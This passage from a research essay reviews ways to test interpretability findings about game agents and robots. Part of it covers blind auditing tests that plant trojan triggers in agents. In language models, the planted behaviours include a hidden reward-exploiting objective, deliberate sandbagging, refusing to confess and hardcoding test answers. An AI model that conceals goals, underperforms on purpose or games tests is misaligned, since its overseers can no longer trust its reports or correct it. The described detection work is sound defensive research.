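More detailed measurements can support more specific claims, but they also make it easier to overinterpret a feature. Jin and colleagues found two action-expert features that, when amplified by 50%, made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher without any failures. One of them came from a random sample meant as a control. In a later experiment, amplifying another feature made the robot lift the bowl about 1 cm higher during the normal task, but not when the robot received an unrelated instruction. This feature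 can adjust a lift already under way, but calling it the "lift" feature would suggest that it can also start one.

### Changing the environment

To say that an agent uses a shortcut is to predict how it will act when two cues that usually occur together are separated, so the most direct test is to separate them and observe what the agent does. Moving the coin in CoinRun and hiding the enemy in Pong are both tests of this kind.

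Changing a cue in the agent's input avoids several problems with internal edits. The change affects every pathway that depends on the cue, including those nobody has found, and the activations come from an input the agent could actually receive. This test also distinguishes between concepts that share a feature. If a feature in CoinRun responds to both the coin and the end wall, switching off that feature can't show which one the agent is following.

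An unfamiliar level might confuse any agent, so the experimenter should also make an equally noticeable change that ought not to matter, such as moving a background object. If performance drops just as much, the agent may be fragile in general, which is a problem but not evidence that it uses that particular shortcut.

Changing the environment has also been informative for robots. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which OpenVLA and another policy, π0, never succeeded on any LIBERO task after the objects were moved slightly, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time at best. This is better evidence than the replay experiment that these policies depend on familiar positions, because the benchmark did not involve interfering with the networks.

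The main difficulty, as with the moved coin, is that someone has to suspect a cue before testing it. Ten candidate cues already give 45 pairs to separate, and the cue the agent uses may not be among the ten. Broad changes, such as moving every object, require less foresight, but if the agent fails, they don't show which cue it was missing.

Discovered features can suggest what to test, even when nobody can name them precisely. For example, Zhang and colleagues' clusters suggested that the policy might use the wall in Ninja and the radar in Jumper as cues. Moving the wall or hiding the radar would test this far better than asking people to rate the clusters.

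### Blind tests with planted behaviour

If researchers already know about a shortcut, they can't easily tell whether a method would have found it without that knowledge. A blind test avoids this problem because one team plants a hidden behaviour, and another team looks for it without being told what it is.

Planting a behaviour in a game agent is straightforward. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an agent trained to play the Atari game Boxing well normally and badly when a trigger appeared. After about 21.5 million frames of training, it won ordinary games by an average of at least 50 points and lost triggered games by at least 50.

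This software came from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviours in neural networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the programme's later tests, which used subtler triggers. One agent crossed a grid safely unless it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, which made it walk into the lava. Another had to remember an object it had seen, and chose the wrong one if the walls had a certain pattern of colours. A simulated vehicle pursued an obstacle when bystanders moved alongside or behind it in formation.

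These triggers could all occur naturally, but random testing would rarely produce some of them. The wall patterns listed in the report have nine squares and at least five colours. If colours are equally likely, a given pattern appears by chance at most once in $5^9$ (about two million) walls.

The submitted detectors distinguished altered agents from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.989 for the lava task, 0.947 for the memory task and 0.950 for the vehicle task. These averages exclude detectors that missed a performance threshold. In the vehicle task, detection was less accurate for agents with higher success rates, which are the ones people are most likely to use.

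However, detecting that an agent has been altered is much easier than explaining how. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that in most rounds of the competitions, teams received a labelled set of clean and altered networks to train their detectors on. A detector could learn how this kind of tampering changes a network's weights without identifying the lava cross. Researchers looking for an ordinary shortcut have no such labelled examples to train a detector on.

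Trigger inversion comes closer to discovery. It searches backwards for an input that makes the network misbehave, which gives researchers a candidate trigger to test. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme. They also report that networks often develop "natural trojans" from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that some of the same methods can help find them. Researchers don't have to guess the exact trigger, but they do have to decide what kinds of input to search.

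In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people recognise an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Then 100 people saw explanations of single decisions and tried to identify the agent's goal. The table gives their accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing.

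| Explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Importance map of the image | 22.5% |

The forecast was useful mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards. Participants were often overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy. This is a good reason not to evaluate discovered concepts by asking people whether they make sense. But the participants chose from a list of four goals, which is far easier than coming up with the right one without a list.

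Tests on language models are less conclusive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately and another tried to identify them. In the trial round, the second team had 40 person-hours to examine three normal models and two altered ones. Including normal models matters because a team that expects to find something in every model can't show how often it raises false alarms.

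Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with a language model so they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models, which they also trained not to confess. The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue. SAEs helped little overall.

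The one clear exception was a version of the model that opposed AI regulation, where the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. With some other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, the SAE surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which were closely related to the planted habit of hardcoding test answers. The investigator still had to turn these features into the right hypothesis, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the habit.

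None of these tests involves finding a planted shortcut in a game agent from its discovered features, although CoinRun would make this fairly easy. One team could train some agents with the coin always at the end of the level and others with the coin in varied places. A second team would receive the agents' features and recordings of ordinary levels, and would describe in its own words what each agent was following. The teams could then check these descriptions by running the agents on levels where the coin had been moved.
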